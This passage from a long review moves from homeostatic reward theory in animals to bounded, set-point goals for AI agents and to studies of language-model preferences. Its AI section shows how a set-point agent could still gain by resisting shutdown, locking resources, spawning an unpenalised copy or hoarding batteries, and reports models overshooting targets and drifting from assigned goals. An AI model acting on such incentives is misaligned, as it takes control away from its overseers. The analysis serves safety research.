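Here V₁ might be the amount of salt that the lever predicts, and m₁ the current value of a unit of salt to the rat. If the lever predicts 1 unit of salt and m₁ is −5, the lever's value is −5. If the rat loses sodium and m₁ rises to 8, the lever's value immediately rises to 8.

The drive formula can produce the same reversal. Three units of salt give a rat a reward of −9 at its set point and +27 if it is 6 units short. The rat only has to remember what the lever predicts and work out the reward from its current state. A version of Keramati and Gutkin's model that learns to predict outcomes does this. A version that stores only how good each action was in each bodily state would contain no useful information about a state the rat had never been in. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a single stored value for each cue, but not against drive reduction as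 a definition of reward.

The calculation also requires the rat's brain to treat the taste of salt as a remedy for missing sodium before the rat has learned that it is one. An innate link seems likely, but it may guide behavior less than the full model implies. Berridge notes that people who run short of salt for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill without craving it, and that the craving can become intense once they come across salt. An animal that planned how to reduce its drive would look for salt without having to come across it first.

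Robinson and Berridge argue that a cue and a bodily state together produce desire, which need not depend on how good the outcome was in the past. This explains the salt-lever result well. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the theory, as they read it, cannot explain why rats' body temperature rises before an alcohol injection, since it is still normal when the cue appears.

### Dopamine and the taste of salt

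Recordings from dopamine neurons broadly support the idea that reward depends on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the neurons' activity fell below its usual level when rats with enough sodium tasted salt. In rats that lacked sodium, salt produced higher peaks than sugar had earlier.

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed comparison in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. They fitted the model to the choices of sodium-depleted rats, which strongly prefer sodium chloride to potassium chloride but drink sodium and lithium chloride about equally. They then compared the model's prediction errors with existing recordings of dopamine release. In both the model and the rats, sodium and lithium produced strong responses while potassium did not, and the first five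 squirts of sodium solution produced stronger responses than the last five.

The fit gives the model only limited support. Duriez and colleagues assumed that inexperienced rats cannot distinguish lithium from sodium by taste, so the model had to respond to both. They also rescaled the responses before comparing them. Each comparison used only five or six rats, so the lack of a significant difference between model and data is weak evidence that the model is right. The decline over ten squirts could also have a simpler cause, since any prediction error shrinks as a reward becomes familiar.

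A newer experiment largely rules out familiarity as the explanation. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation* (2026), Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues gave sodium-depleted rats either a strong or a weak salt solution. Their appetite for salt faded during the session only with the strong solution, and dopamine release followed a similar pattern. If familiarity were the cause, both solutions should have had this effect. In the rats that reached satiation, the change came only after they had received enough sodium to replace a typical loss, and dopamine fell just before behaviour changed.

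The change was also sharp, which the formula does not predict with the exponents used here. As a rat goes from 6 units short to its set point one unit at a time, the rewards fall gradually from 11 to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the next unit has a reward of −1. If n and m were equal, the reward for each unit would be 1 up to the set point and −1 beyond it, but a greater shortage would no longer make salt more rewarding. This does not refute the model, because dopamine is supposed to signal prediction errors and not reward itself, but it does suggest that a smooth drive function is incomplete.

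### Eating an unbalanced diet

A single meal or session shows little about how an animal balances several needs over time. Biologists study this by giving animals a food with the wrong mix of nutrients. Suppose an animal's target is 10 units of protein and 10 of carbohydrate, but its only food contains twice as much carbohydrate as protein. It cannot reach both targets. Animals compromise in several ways, and researchers have observed these three in locusts:

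| Rule | Protein eaten | Carbohydrate eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close to the target as possible | 6 | 12 |
| Make the shortage of one nutrient equal the excess of the other | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Meet the protein target and ignore carbohydrate | 10 | 20 |

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, reproduced all three rules with a simulated four-legged animal. It had to learn to walk around an enclosure and collect red and blue balls of food, which supplied two imaginary nutrients. Its reward was the fall in its squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. Only the metabolism differed between the rules, while the reward function stayed the same. In the version for the second rule, for example, an excess of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other.

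The agent learned to walk and feed itself with no other goal, which is impressive. The simulation is weaker evidence about why animals follow these rules, because Yoshida and colleagues chose a metabolism to suit each rule. They could also move the animal from the first rule towards the third without changing its metabolism, by giving one nutrient up to 16 times as much weight in the drive. With that weight on protein, the animal in the example would eat 9 units of protein and 18 of carbohydrate. Records of what an animal eats therefore cannot show whether it cares little about a nutrient or gets rid of the excess.

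The first rule also fit imperfectly, since the simulated animals ate more than it predicts when the food contained mostly the red nutrient. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the animals had learned in training to head for blue balls when they lacked the blue nutrient, and kept doing so in the test, where every ball had the same mostly red contents. If so, they were following a habit that had helped them get the blue nutrient in training, much like the rats that kept pressing a lever for sugar they no longer wanted.

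### Set points that move

In the textbook account, homeostasis corrects deviations from a set point after they occur. But *Biological Prescience* notes that blood pressure, insulin secretion and body temperature all vary regularly over the day, which is hard to reconcile with fixed set points. The neuroscientist Peter Sterling therefore wants to replace the concept of homeostasis with allostasis, in which the brain predicts the body's needs and adjusts its targets in advance. According to *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, critics reply that Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon, who developed the idea of homeostasis, already recognised that the body's variables change. The claim that regulation is often predictive is much less disputed, and *Bridging physiology and psychology* (2026) calls the move from reactive to predictive regulation a major advance.

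Keramati and Gutkin's agents learn to prepare for a disturbance while their set points stay fixed, so the model already handles prediction. It must be changed to allow moving set points. The proof still works if each drive uses the set point in force at the time, but the animal can then gain or lose reward without any change in its body. If the target temperature rises by 2 degrees while body temperature stays the same, the drive goes from 0 to 4 and the animal is punished. An animal that could influence its own targets could earn reward by moving them to match its body's current state.

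Like appeals to unmeasured hunger, moving set points can explain away almost any result. Researchers may agree on what happened but be unable to tell whether a set point has moved. For example, a record of body temperature during an infection fits two accounts. The target temperature may have risen, or, as the 2025 review suggests, it may have stayed the same while the body tolerated a fever for a time because it helps to fight the infection.

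Some biologists doubt that variables such as body weight have set points. These variables may instead settle as water does in a bath with the tap running and the plug out, where the level stops changing once outflow equals inflow, although nothing in the bath represents that level. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can still write down a function that is lowest at the settling level and treat it as the drive. This is enough for an as-if description, but it does not show that a brain calculates reward from the function, as their theory of learning requires.

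### Needs without a set point

Mating and curiosity are harder to describe as correcting a deficit. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending the theory to social rewards and novelty is a key challenge, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. The theory can explain some curiosity, since a well-fed animal that explores may find food for when it is next hungry. But under the theory, an animal whose needs were all met, now and for the foreseeable future, would have no reason to do anything.

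One response is to add more set points. The 2025 review cites a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points, and recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus track how much company a mouse has had. Company is a promising candidate because an isolated animal may seek more of it until it has had enough. Money is a weaker candidate, since people often raise their financial goals after meeting them.

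Adding set points freely would also undermine one of the theory's main advantages, which is that it avoids a circular definition of reward. Keramati and Gutkin complain that psychologists define reward as what animals seek, then say that animals seek things because they are rewarding. Their own definition isn't circular because researchers can measure blood sugar or temperature independently of what the animal chooses. But explaining exploration by a "curiosity set point" would be circular if the only evidence for the set point were that the animal explores.

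### A utility function that depends on the body

Homeostasis can be described as maximising utility, even though a regulated animal wants enough of each thing instead of as much as possible. The negative of the drive is a utility function over states of the body, and it is highest when every variable is at its set point. The theorem shows that an animal can maximise this function by maximising reward in the usual way.

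How much an animal values food or water depends on the state of its body. Using the same exponents as before, suppose an animal is 6 units short of food and 3 short of water. Three units of food would give a reward of about 24.4, and three of water only about 1.1, so it should eat. If the shortages were reversed, it should drink. As with the starlings, the preference seems to reverse only if the observer ignores the state of the body, and a single function fits both choices.

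This function has more empirical content than one that an observer constructs after seeing the choices. If researchers measure the internal variables and set points in advance, the function implies, for instance, that an animal with no other needs will refuse food that would take it further above its set point. Like the monkeys' preferences about salt water, the function violates GARP's assumption that more is always better. But a set point cannot explain why hungry, thirsty rats left part of their food and water allowance unused.

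## Giving artificial agents set points instead of quantities to maximise

An animal that regulates its temperature gains nothing from extra warmth once it is warm enough. Designers usually give artificial agents goals such as profit or points in a game, where more is always better. Some AI safety researchers think agents would be less likely to do something extreme if they had set points instead. This is partly right, because set points limit what an agent can gain and make it balance several goals. But an agent at its set point can still gain from gathering reserves and resisting interruption. Also, telling a language model to hold two quantities steady doesn't guarantee that it will.

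### The case for bounded goals

Roland Pihlakas proposed homeostatic goals for AI in essays from 2017 and 2018. Pihlakas and Three Laws (a co-author's forum name) bring the argument together in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025). They address the problem of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has a single goal with no upper limit.

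An agent with a set point of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then rest. Having too many would count against it, just as overeating harms an animal. This is stricter than asking an agent not to try too hard, since the agent must actively avoid excess. It would also have several needs that cannot replace one another, as water cannot replace food. The penalty for neglecting one need would keep growing, so going to extremes for another would rarely be worthwhile. Pihlakas and Three Laws also expect such an agent to be easier to correct or switch off, because it has less at stake. For goals with no natural limit, such as earning money, they recommend diminishing returns.

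### How squaring enforces balance

Pihlakas and Three Laws suggest adding up losses that grow faster than the deviations, such as their squares. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between goals A and B. Each goal is 10 units below its set point, and each unit of effort raises one goal by 1.

| Effort on A and B | Remaining shortfalls | Sum of shortfalls | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
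| 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 | 68 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 50 |

If the loss is the plain sum, every split is equally good when the goals count equally, but if A counts even slightly more than B, the agent should spend everything on A. With squares, a 10% advantage for A moves the best split only to about 5.2 for A and 4.8 for B. The negative of the squared loss is concave, so progress on a goal is worth less the closer the goal is to its set point.

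Even when an agent's utility is concave in each good, a large amount of one can make up for having none of another. If utility is √A + √B, for example, 5 units of each give about 4.5, but 100 units of A and none of B give 10. With set points, going past the target for A can't make up for a shortage of B.

The agent will still damage one goal to repair another. Suppose A is at its set point, B is 10 units short, and the agent can move units from A to B. It should move 5, which cuts the loss from 100 to 50. Pihlakas and Three Laws would include safety rules among the goals, as soft constraints that the agent can trade off to a limited extent. If A measured compliance with a safety rule, a large enough shortfall in B would justify breaking the rule, and anyone who wanted it broken could try to create that shortfall.

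### What an agent at its set point can still gain

Suppose an agent has to keep 100 paperclips in a bin that people take from and add to. Let X be the number of paperclips, s the set point and μ the average of X. Then

average of (X − s)² = (μ − s)² + variance of X

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is zero if the agent keeps the average at exactly 100. But if the bin holds 98 paperclips half the time and 102 the other half, the variance and the expected loss are both 4. The agent can then reduce the loss only by making the number vary less. It could lock the bin, or store spare paperclips to replace missing ones at once.

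The agent could also stop people from interrupting it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the agent off, and that the number would then fall to 80, which is 20 below the set point. This adds about 0.01 × 20² = 4 to the expected loss. Preventing the interruption would therefore reduce the expected loss about as much as eliminating all the everyday variation.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar point with the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites his example to show that even a simple goal can give an agent a reason to survive. The paper also describes a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, in many environments, the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to lead to states with more power. They define a state's power as its average value across a wide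 range of reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also considers agents with randomly generated utility functions. Designers don't choose set points at random, so these results don't settle whether homeostatic agents have the same incentive, but the paperclip calculation shows that they can.

The agent may not act on that incentive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the step from "power would help agents achieve most goals" to "agents will pursue power". If the paperclip agent would lose 5 through the effort of blocking the off switch, it should leave the switch alone, because it would gain only 4. Pihlakas's point about lower stakes is a good one here, because an agent with no upper limit on its goal could lose far more by being switched off.

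Other goals also compete for the agent's effort, so it should stop building walls around the bin when something else needs attention. This works less well when all its other goals are satisfied, because a homeostatic agent is supposed to rest then but also has the most effort to spare for reducing variance. A designer could penalise effort, but the agent could then start a copy of itself without that penalty and leave the guarding to the copy. Any damage the copy did would count against the original agent's other goals only if those goals covered it.

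The incentive to resist shutdown also depends on how the designer counts what happens afterwards. The calculation above assumes that the agent's loss includes what happens to the paperclips after someone switches it off. If the designer instead adds up the agent's squared deviation at each step and stops counting at shutdown, shutdown ends the agent's losses, so the agent has a reason to bring it about. If reward is the fall in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, shutdown affects total reward as if the drive had stayed at its last level. An agent at its set point then loses nothing by being shut down, but one far from its set point loses the chance to recover.

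### What a dead band changes

A dead band is a range around the set point within which deviations carry no penalty. Suppose the paperclip agent has a dead band of 5 on either side of 100, and its penalty is the square of the distance beyond that band. Having 98 or 102 paperclips then carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to lock the bin against everyday changes.

The dead band only partly removes the incentive to prevent rare, large deviations. A shutdown that left 80 paperclips would still be 15 below the band. A 1% chance of this carries an expected penalty of 0.01 × 15² = 2.25, so more than half of the original incentive to resist remains. The same holds for a 1% chance that the agent has miscounted by 20, which gives it a reason to keep checking.

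Small disturbances can also add up. If the number goes up or down by 1 at random every hour and nobody corrects it, it will leave the dead band after 36 hours on average. The agent can ignore most of these changes but must remain able to act.

A cap on the loss would deal with rare disasters more directly. If the loss from any deviation is at most 10, a 1% chance of shutdown adds at most 0.1 to the expected loss. But once the number was so far from 100 that the loss reached the cap, the agent would have no reason to stop it from moving further away.

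### Aiming for an average

Aspiration-based designs can give an agent a goal that doesn't depend on variance. In the simplest version, the agent must make the *average* of some total equal to a target. If the average only had to be at least the target, the agent would still be free to maximise.

Suppose an agent should bring home 5 apples on average from a shop that sells them in packs of three, and it can buy one or two packs. It buys two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3, because 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 3 = 5. A longer task takes several steps:

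1. The agent calculates the lowest and highest averages it could achieve from each situation.
2. It picks one action that would put it at or below its target and another that would put it at or above the target.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
4. It adjusts the target to the situation it ends up in and repeats the process.

If the agent's model of the world is correct, it can achieve any average between the lowest and highest that its available actions would produce. This also weakens its incentive to resist interruption. Suppose its target is an average of five apples, and there is a 10% chance that someone will send it home before it reaches the shop. It can compensate by aiming for an average of about 5.6 apples when it does get there. If the chance is 20%, it would have to aim for 6.25, which is more than it can buy, so it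 would need to reduce the risk of interruption to meet its target.

The disadvantage is that an agent can meet a target for an average by mixing extreme outcomes. An agent that had to restore the pre-industrial climate could achieve the right average temperature by choosing at random between an ice age and runaway warming. Designers therefore need further rules for choosing among the many policies that meet the target, and simple rules can have unintended results. Suppose an agent has to end the week with 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. One rule, which keeps its remaining target away from the limits of what is achievable, makes it pick six on each of the first two days. Another, which penalises large daily changes, makes it pick none for four days, two on the fifth and six on each of the last two.

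People also often want low variance. Nobody would accept a heating system that kept a room at 0 degrees half the time and 40 degrees the other half, even though the average is 20. An agent that ignores variance may be safer, but it provides only part of what people want.

### Language models with two set points

These arguments assume that the agent pursues the goal its designer gives it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tests whether language models do so when the goal includes set points or diminishing returns. It covers four text-based tasks of 100 steps each, with ten runs per model. At each step the model received the current quantities, replied with the amounts to consume or harvest, and then received a reward, or a separate reward for each goal if there were two. The history of the run stayed in its prompt.

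| Task | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| One set point | Keep one level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two set points | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models drove one level far above its target in some runs |
| Two open-ended goals | Divide up to 10 units per step between goals with diminishing returns | Both models tended to put everything into one goal |
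| Renewable resource | Harvest potatoes, which regrow faster if more remain | GPT-4o mini often took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

In the task with one set point, the level changes at every step by a random whole number from −5 to 3. These nine numbers average −1, so the model has to consume 1 unit per step on average to keep the level steady. If it consumed 2 units every time, the level would be about 100 too high by the end. The model cannot consume a negative amount, so it can correct an excess only by waiting for the level to fall. It is not penalised for small errors that stay within a dead band of 10 units around the target.

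With two set points, the models usually began well. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels for about 40 steps, then kept consuming the second resource when it needed no more. That level ended 227 above its target of 100. In another run, the second level was 48 too high, and the model correctly waited while the excess fell to 31, but then started adding 5 units at a time and finished 131 above the target.

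The most extreme run reached almost 11,000 above the target. GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource, then 20, 25, 30 and so on, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 in a single step. It still kept the first level within 6 units of its target in the last few steps, so it had not lost track of the whole task.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models usually did not recover after such a change. In the task with two open-ended goals, explicitly telling the models to balance the goals helped notably but did not prevent every failure.

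The paper shows that these failures happen, but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified them by reading the logs, and they give selected excerpts but no overall failure rates. Both models also date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

### Imitation or a new goal

Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations. The models may copy patterns in their own earlier replies. They may default to maximising when uncertain, perhaps because developers train them on plain sums of rewards, which make it easy to neglect one goal. Long repetition may also disturb their internal activity. Copying has the most support, largely from the numbers in the excerpts.

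The supply of each resource was unlimited, so a model maximising the second one could have taken a million units at once. GPT-4o mini increased its consumption by 5 at a time. In the run that ended 227 above the target, its consumption over the last ten steps was 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. A maximiser would not have cut back, and a regulator would have stopped consuming altogether. Continuing a sequence of numbers could easily produce both the steady increases and the gradual decline.

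The task with two open-ended goals shows the same thing. In one run, GPT-4o mini split its 10 units into 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, until it reached 0 and 10, which it was still choosing when the run ended. Saying that the model maximises the second goal describes the final split but not the orderly steps that led to it.

Other experiments show that language models are prone to this. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) found that the models can extend numerical patterns in their prompts. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stick to their earlier reasoning to about the same degree whether it was good or bad.

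Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested models on eight kinds of task, including mazes and web shopping. Whenever the history reached twelve exchanges, they deleted all but the latest. GPT-4o mini, one of the models in BioBlue, scored 71.1 on average with this method and 64.6 with the full history. The tasks did not involve set points, and a shorter prompt may also help for reasons other than reduced copying. But the models' attention to the matching positions in their earlier replies also fell, which would be expected if they were copying less.

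A better model that takes over from an agent that has drifted from its goal can also continue the drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise the profits of a simulated investment fund, but also sent them messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o mini drifted away from the profit goal, while the newer models kept to it over 30 steps. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

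In a related test, models that took over such a run put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the unprofitable ones they already held. They seemed to apply the current goal to new investments without correcting earlier ones, much as GPT-4o mini did not let an excess run down. The models may have been imitating the earlier behaviour, or they may have treated the history as evidence of what the user wanted. Menon and colleagues also found that clearer instructions reduced the drift in some models, especially GPT-5 mini.

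A later version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours the explanation that models imitate their own earlier replies, but leaves open why the failures occur only with more than one goal. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes showing the model only the current state. A model needs only the current levels to choose well in these tasks, and without a history it would have no earlier replies to copy. If it still drove a level upwards, imitation could not be the cause. He notes that a model might also take a level that is far too high as a cue to push it higher.

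*LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) describes a language model that succeeded in a similar situation. It had to equalise the information carried by eight radio channels while seeing only their current state. Halfway through the run, the experimenters made the strong channels weak and the weak ones strong. The model reversed its priorities the next time the program called it, and the remaining imbalance was 60% smaller than with fixed, equal priorities. This fits the imitation account, but the program called the model only once every 20 steps in a 300-step run, and the experimenters did not compare it with a model that could see its history.

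### Newer models and outside controllers

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of BioBlue with models from 2026. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested five models on longer runs, where they had to follow a changing target temperature for about 360 one-minute steps. In some runs they also had to use the heater or the fan as little as possible. But the two best models, GPT-4o and Qwen-3 14B, are also old.

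*Narrow and Deep* (2026) tests newer models on real industrial equipment. GLM-5.2 and gpt-5.6-sol had to raise the dew point of the air leaving a chamber into a band from −24 to −21 °C by adjusting a humidity setting. A run could end as soon as the model declared it had finished. The task therefore tests whether a model can reach a band, whereas the failures in BioBlue occurred when models had to stay near a target for many steps.

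An engineer can use a separate program to hold a set point instead of relying on a language model to do it. In BioBlue's task with two set points, a simple program could consume whatever each level lacked and otherwise do nothing. *Gubernaut* (2026) puts a conventional controller around language models to keep their replies calm when users provoke or flatter them. Replies became calmer under attack, although GPT-5.5 improved little. In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe describes a controller with six linked thermostats that reports its state to the model in words. In repeated games, models with this controller varied how much they cooperated depending on their opponent.

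*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes two levels of control. A fast process would keep the agent close to its current target, and a slow one would revise that target if the agent kept straying from it. Such a system would have to distinguish a bad target from bad behaviour. If it treated GPT-4o mini's repeated overconsumption as a sign that the target was too low, it would move the target in the wrong direction.

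### Making another agent's needs count

An agent that regulates only itself has no reason to care what happens to anyone else. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) looked for conditions under which such agents would help each other. Their simplest experiment imitates one in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step unless it eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

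Yoshida and Man trained possessors in four conditions. In the first, the possessor regulated only its own energy. In the second, it could also see the partner's energy. In the third, it could not see the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive counted towards its own. In the fourth, it could see the partner's energy and also had this coupling between drives. Only possessors with the coupling kept their partners alive for long.

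This follows from the drive formula, in which low energy adds about 2.9 to an agent's drive. If the possessor has high energy and passes the food, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its drive by 0.29 on average. It gets something in return only if the agents are coupled. Feeding a partner with low energy then reduces the possessor's own drive by half of 2.9, or about 1.5, so helping is clearly worthwhile.

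Possessors that had the coupling but could not see the partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that could also see the partner's energy were more likely to pass food when it was low. In a larger environment where both agents could move, coupled agents learned to carry food to a partner too weak to fetch its own.

In another experiment, the possessor had to infer the partner's state from its outward expression. It learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then applied the same relationship to the partner. When the possessor used this inference in a corridor where it had to carry the food, runs lasted about 2,800 steps with coupling and about 340 without it. The method worked because both agents expressed their states identically. An AI could not safely assume that a person's expressions mean what its own would.

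The agents learned to help, as expected, because the coupling made helping rewarding. Information about a partner's need did not lead them to help on its own, which is the more useful finding. An agent built to look after people would also need safeguards against helping in ways they don't want. If its loss included the squared deviations of a person's health, it could reduce these deviations by keeping the person indoors. It might also gain by changing the person's expression instead of their condition, which the simulated agents could not do.

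### What a body supplies

An animal's set points matter to it whether or not anyone rewards it for reaching them. If its temperature or blood sugar moves too far outside its normal range, the animal becomes less able to act and eventually dies. Yoshida and Man call a body vulnerable if its internal state affects the agent's ability to regulate that state. A weak animal, for example, finds it harder to get the food that would make it stronger.

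Nothing comparable happened to the language models in BioBlue. When a level was almost 11,000 above its target, the model was still able to reply as before, and the run continued to step 100. The level was only a number in the prompt, and its target could have been any other number.

Yoshida and Man gave their mobile agents a simple version of vulnerability. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move, and the run ended if its energy fell below −1. Outside a simulation, a battery can make a robot vulnerable in a similar way, since the robot stops when the battery is empty. A program that has to pay for its own computing could also stop when its money runs out.

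Ending runs in this way would remove agents that lose control of a variable, but it would also give the remaining agents a reason to protect whatever keeps them running. A robot that stops when its battery is empty can gain from hoarding batteries and from preventing people from unplugging its charger, which set points were supposed to discourage.

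## Whether language models have preferences as animals do

When language models choose between pairs of described outcomes, their choices usually fit a utility function, and larger models' choices fit better. But the choices also depend on things that should make no difference, such as which outcome comes first. A choice shows only which of two things an animal prefers, so animal welfare researchers also measure how hard the animal will work to get what it prefers. In the nearest equivalent test for language models, a 2026 experiment, models wrote no better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly. This is fairly good evidence that the fitted utilities don't motivate models as food motivates a hungry rat, although the prize was only a sentence in a prompt.

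### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a method that much of the later work follows. They put together 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so instead of asking about all of them, they used a program to pick the pairs likely to be most informative.

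A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μx and variance σx², and y has μy and σy², then

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a houseplant 0, each with a variance of ½. The expression in brackets is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the recorded answers. The researchers then check how often the fitted utilities predict answers that they left out of the fit, which is called held-out accuracy.

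Held-out accuracy rose with model size. Cycles made up less than 1% of triples in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choice and 5.4% for Yamada's hungry marmosets. But the marmosets saw each pair only twice, while the models' preferences came from pooled answers to repeated questions.

The pooling also hides one kind of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. A model that replies "A" both times has chosen a different outcome each time, but the combined record shows it as indifferent. Combining the answers is a reasonable way to remove a bias towards the first option. But as with the worms' average choices, the average can be consistent even when the individual answers are not.

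Other results suggest that the fitted utilities are more than a summary of the answers. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from a model's internal activity with a linear formula. Like the orbitofrontal signals in monkeys, this shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose. When they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

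The paper's most striking results are exchange rates. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated such rates by fitting a curve to each country,

utility of saving N people = a × ln N + b

and finding the numbers at which two curves give equal utility. If the slope a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. Suppose a model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time. With the variances used above, this is a difference in b of about 1.15. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 3, but if a is 0.5 it is about 10. A tenfold rate can therefore arise because nationality has a large effect on the answers, or because the number of people has a small one. The second possibility is much less sinister, although nobody would want a model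 with either bias to allocate medical aid.

### Choices that depend on irrelevant features

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to reply with a single letter. A language model produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next piece of text, and converts the scores into probabilities. If "A" has a score of 2, "B" has a score of 1 and nothing else is likely, the model replies "A" 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster could read these scores directly in seven of the models.

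The scores play the same mathematical role as utilities in economists' models of noisy choice. But a program that followed a fixed list of rules would also have to produce a score for each letter if it generated text in this way. So we can't tell from the scores whether the model weighed one portfolio against the other, just as we couldn't tell which of the two food-collecting robots stored numbers by watching them.

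All twelve models consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Their choices were mostly transitive. To measure independence of irrelevant alternatives, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others and checked whether the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed. An independence score of 1 means the odds did not change.

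| Model | Transitivity | Independence | Change in odds that gives this independence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3 times |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3 times |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 6 times |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15 times |

If a model favours one portfolio over another by 3 to 1, and the useless third portfolio multiplies the odds by 15, the odds become 45 to 1 but the favourite stays the same. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. The slime mould's decoy had a more serious effect, because it turned near-indifference between two patches into a clear preference.

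The models did worst when the two portfolios were identical. An unbiased chooser would pick each letter half the time, but several models picked the same letter almost every time. All but one of the seven open models favoured the first option. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are the same. It could matter when the portfolios are nearly the same, and the transitivity scores would not reveal it, because the researchers had corrected for position. Suppose position adds 5 to the score of "A" and a real preference adds 1 to the score of the better portfolio. The gap between "A" and "B" is 6 if the better portfolio comes first and 4 if it comes second. Half the difference between these gaps is 1, which matches the real preference, but the model would still reply "A" almost every time in both orders.

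The choices also yielded an estimate of how averse each model is to risk. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Consider a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 35%. With GPT-4o's estimated β of 0.007, the safe one has a utility of 4.1 and the risky one 2.4. With Claude 4.5 Haiku's β of 0.004, the figures are 4.5 and 6.5. Someone who asked both models for advice would probably get opposite answers. Buchanan and Foster could also train a small model to have a β that they had chosen in advance, so at least this preference is easy to replace.

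Models' choices depend on wording as well as position. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between ordinary and premium products. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the prompt contained a cue about pleasure instead of practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, but a treat is arguably a good reason to spend more. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account is a better example of an irrelevant feature, and it raised premium choices by only 36%. People show similar effects, so although these results are evidence that models lack a fixed scale of value, they are not evidence that models lack human-like preferences.

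### Budgets and dollar values

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for amounts of money, whereas the portfolio tests involved only choices. Each prompt described a person's tastes and asked either how much that person would pay for something or how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another.

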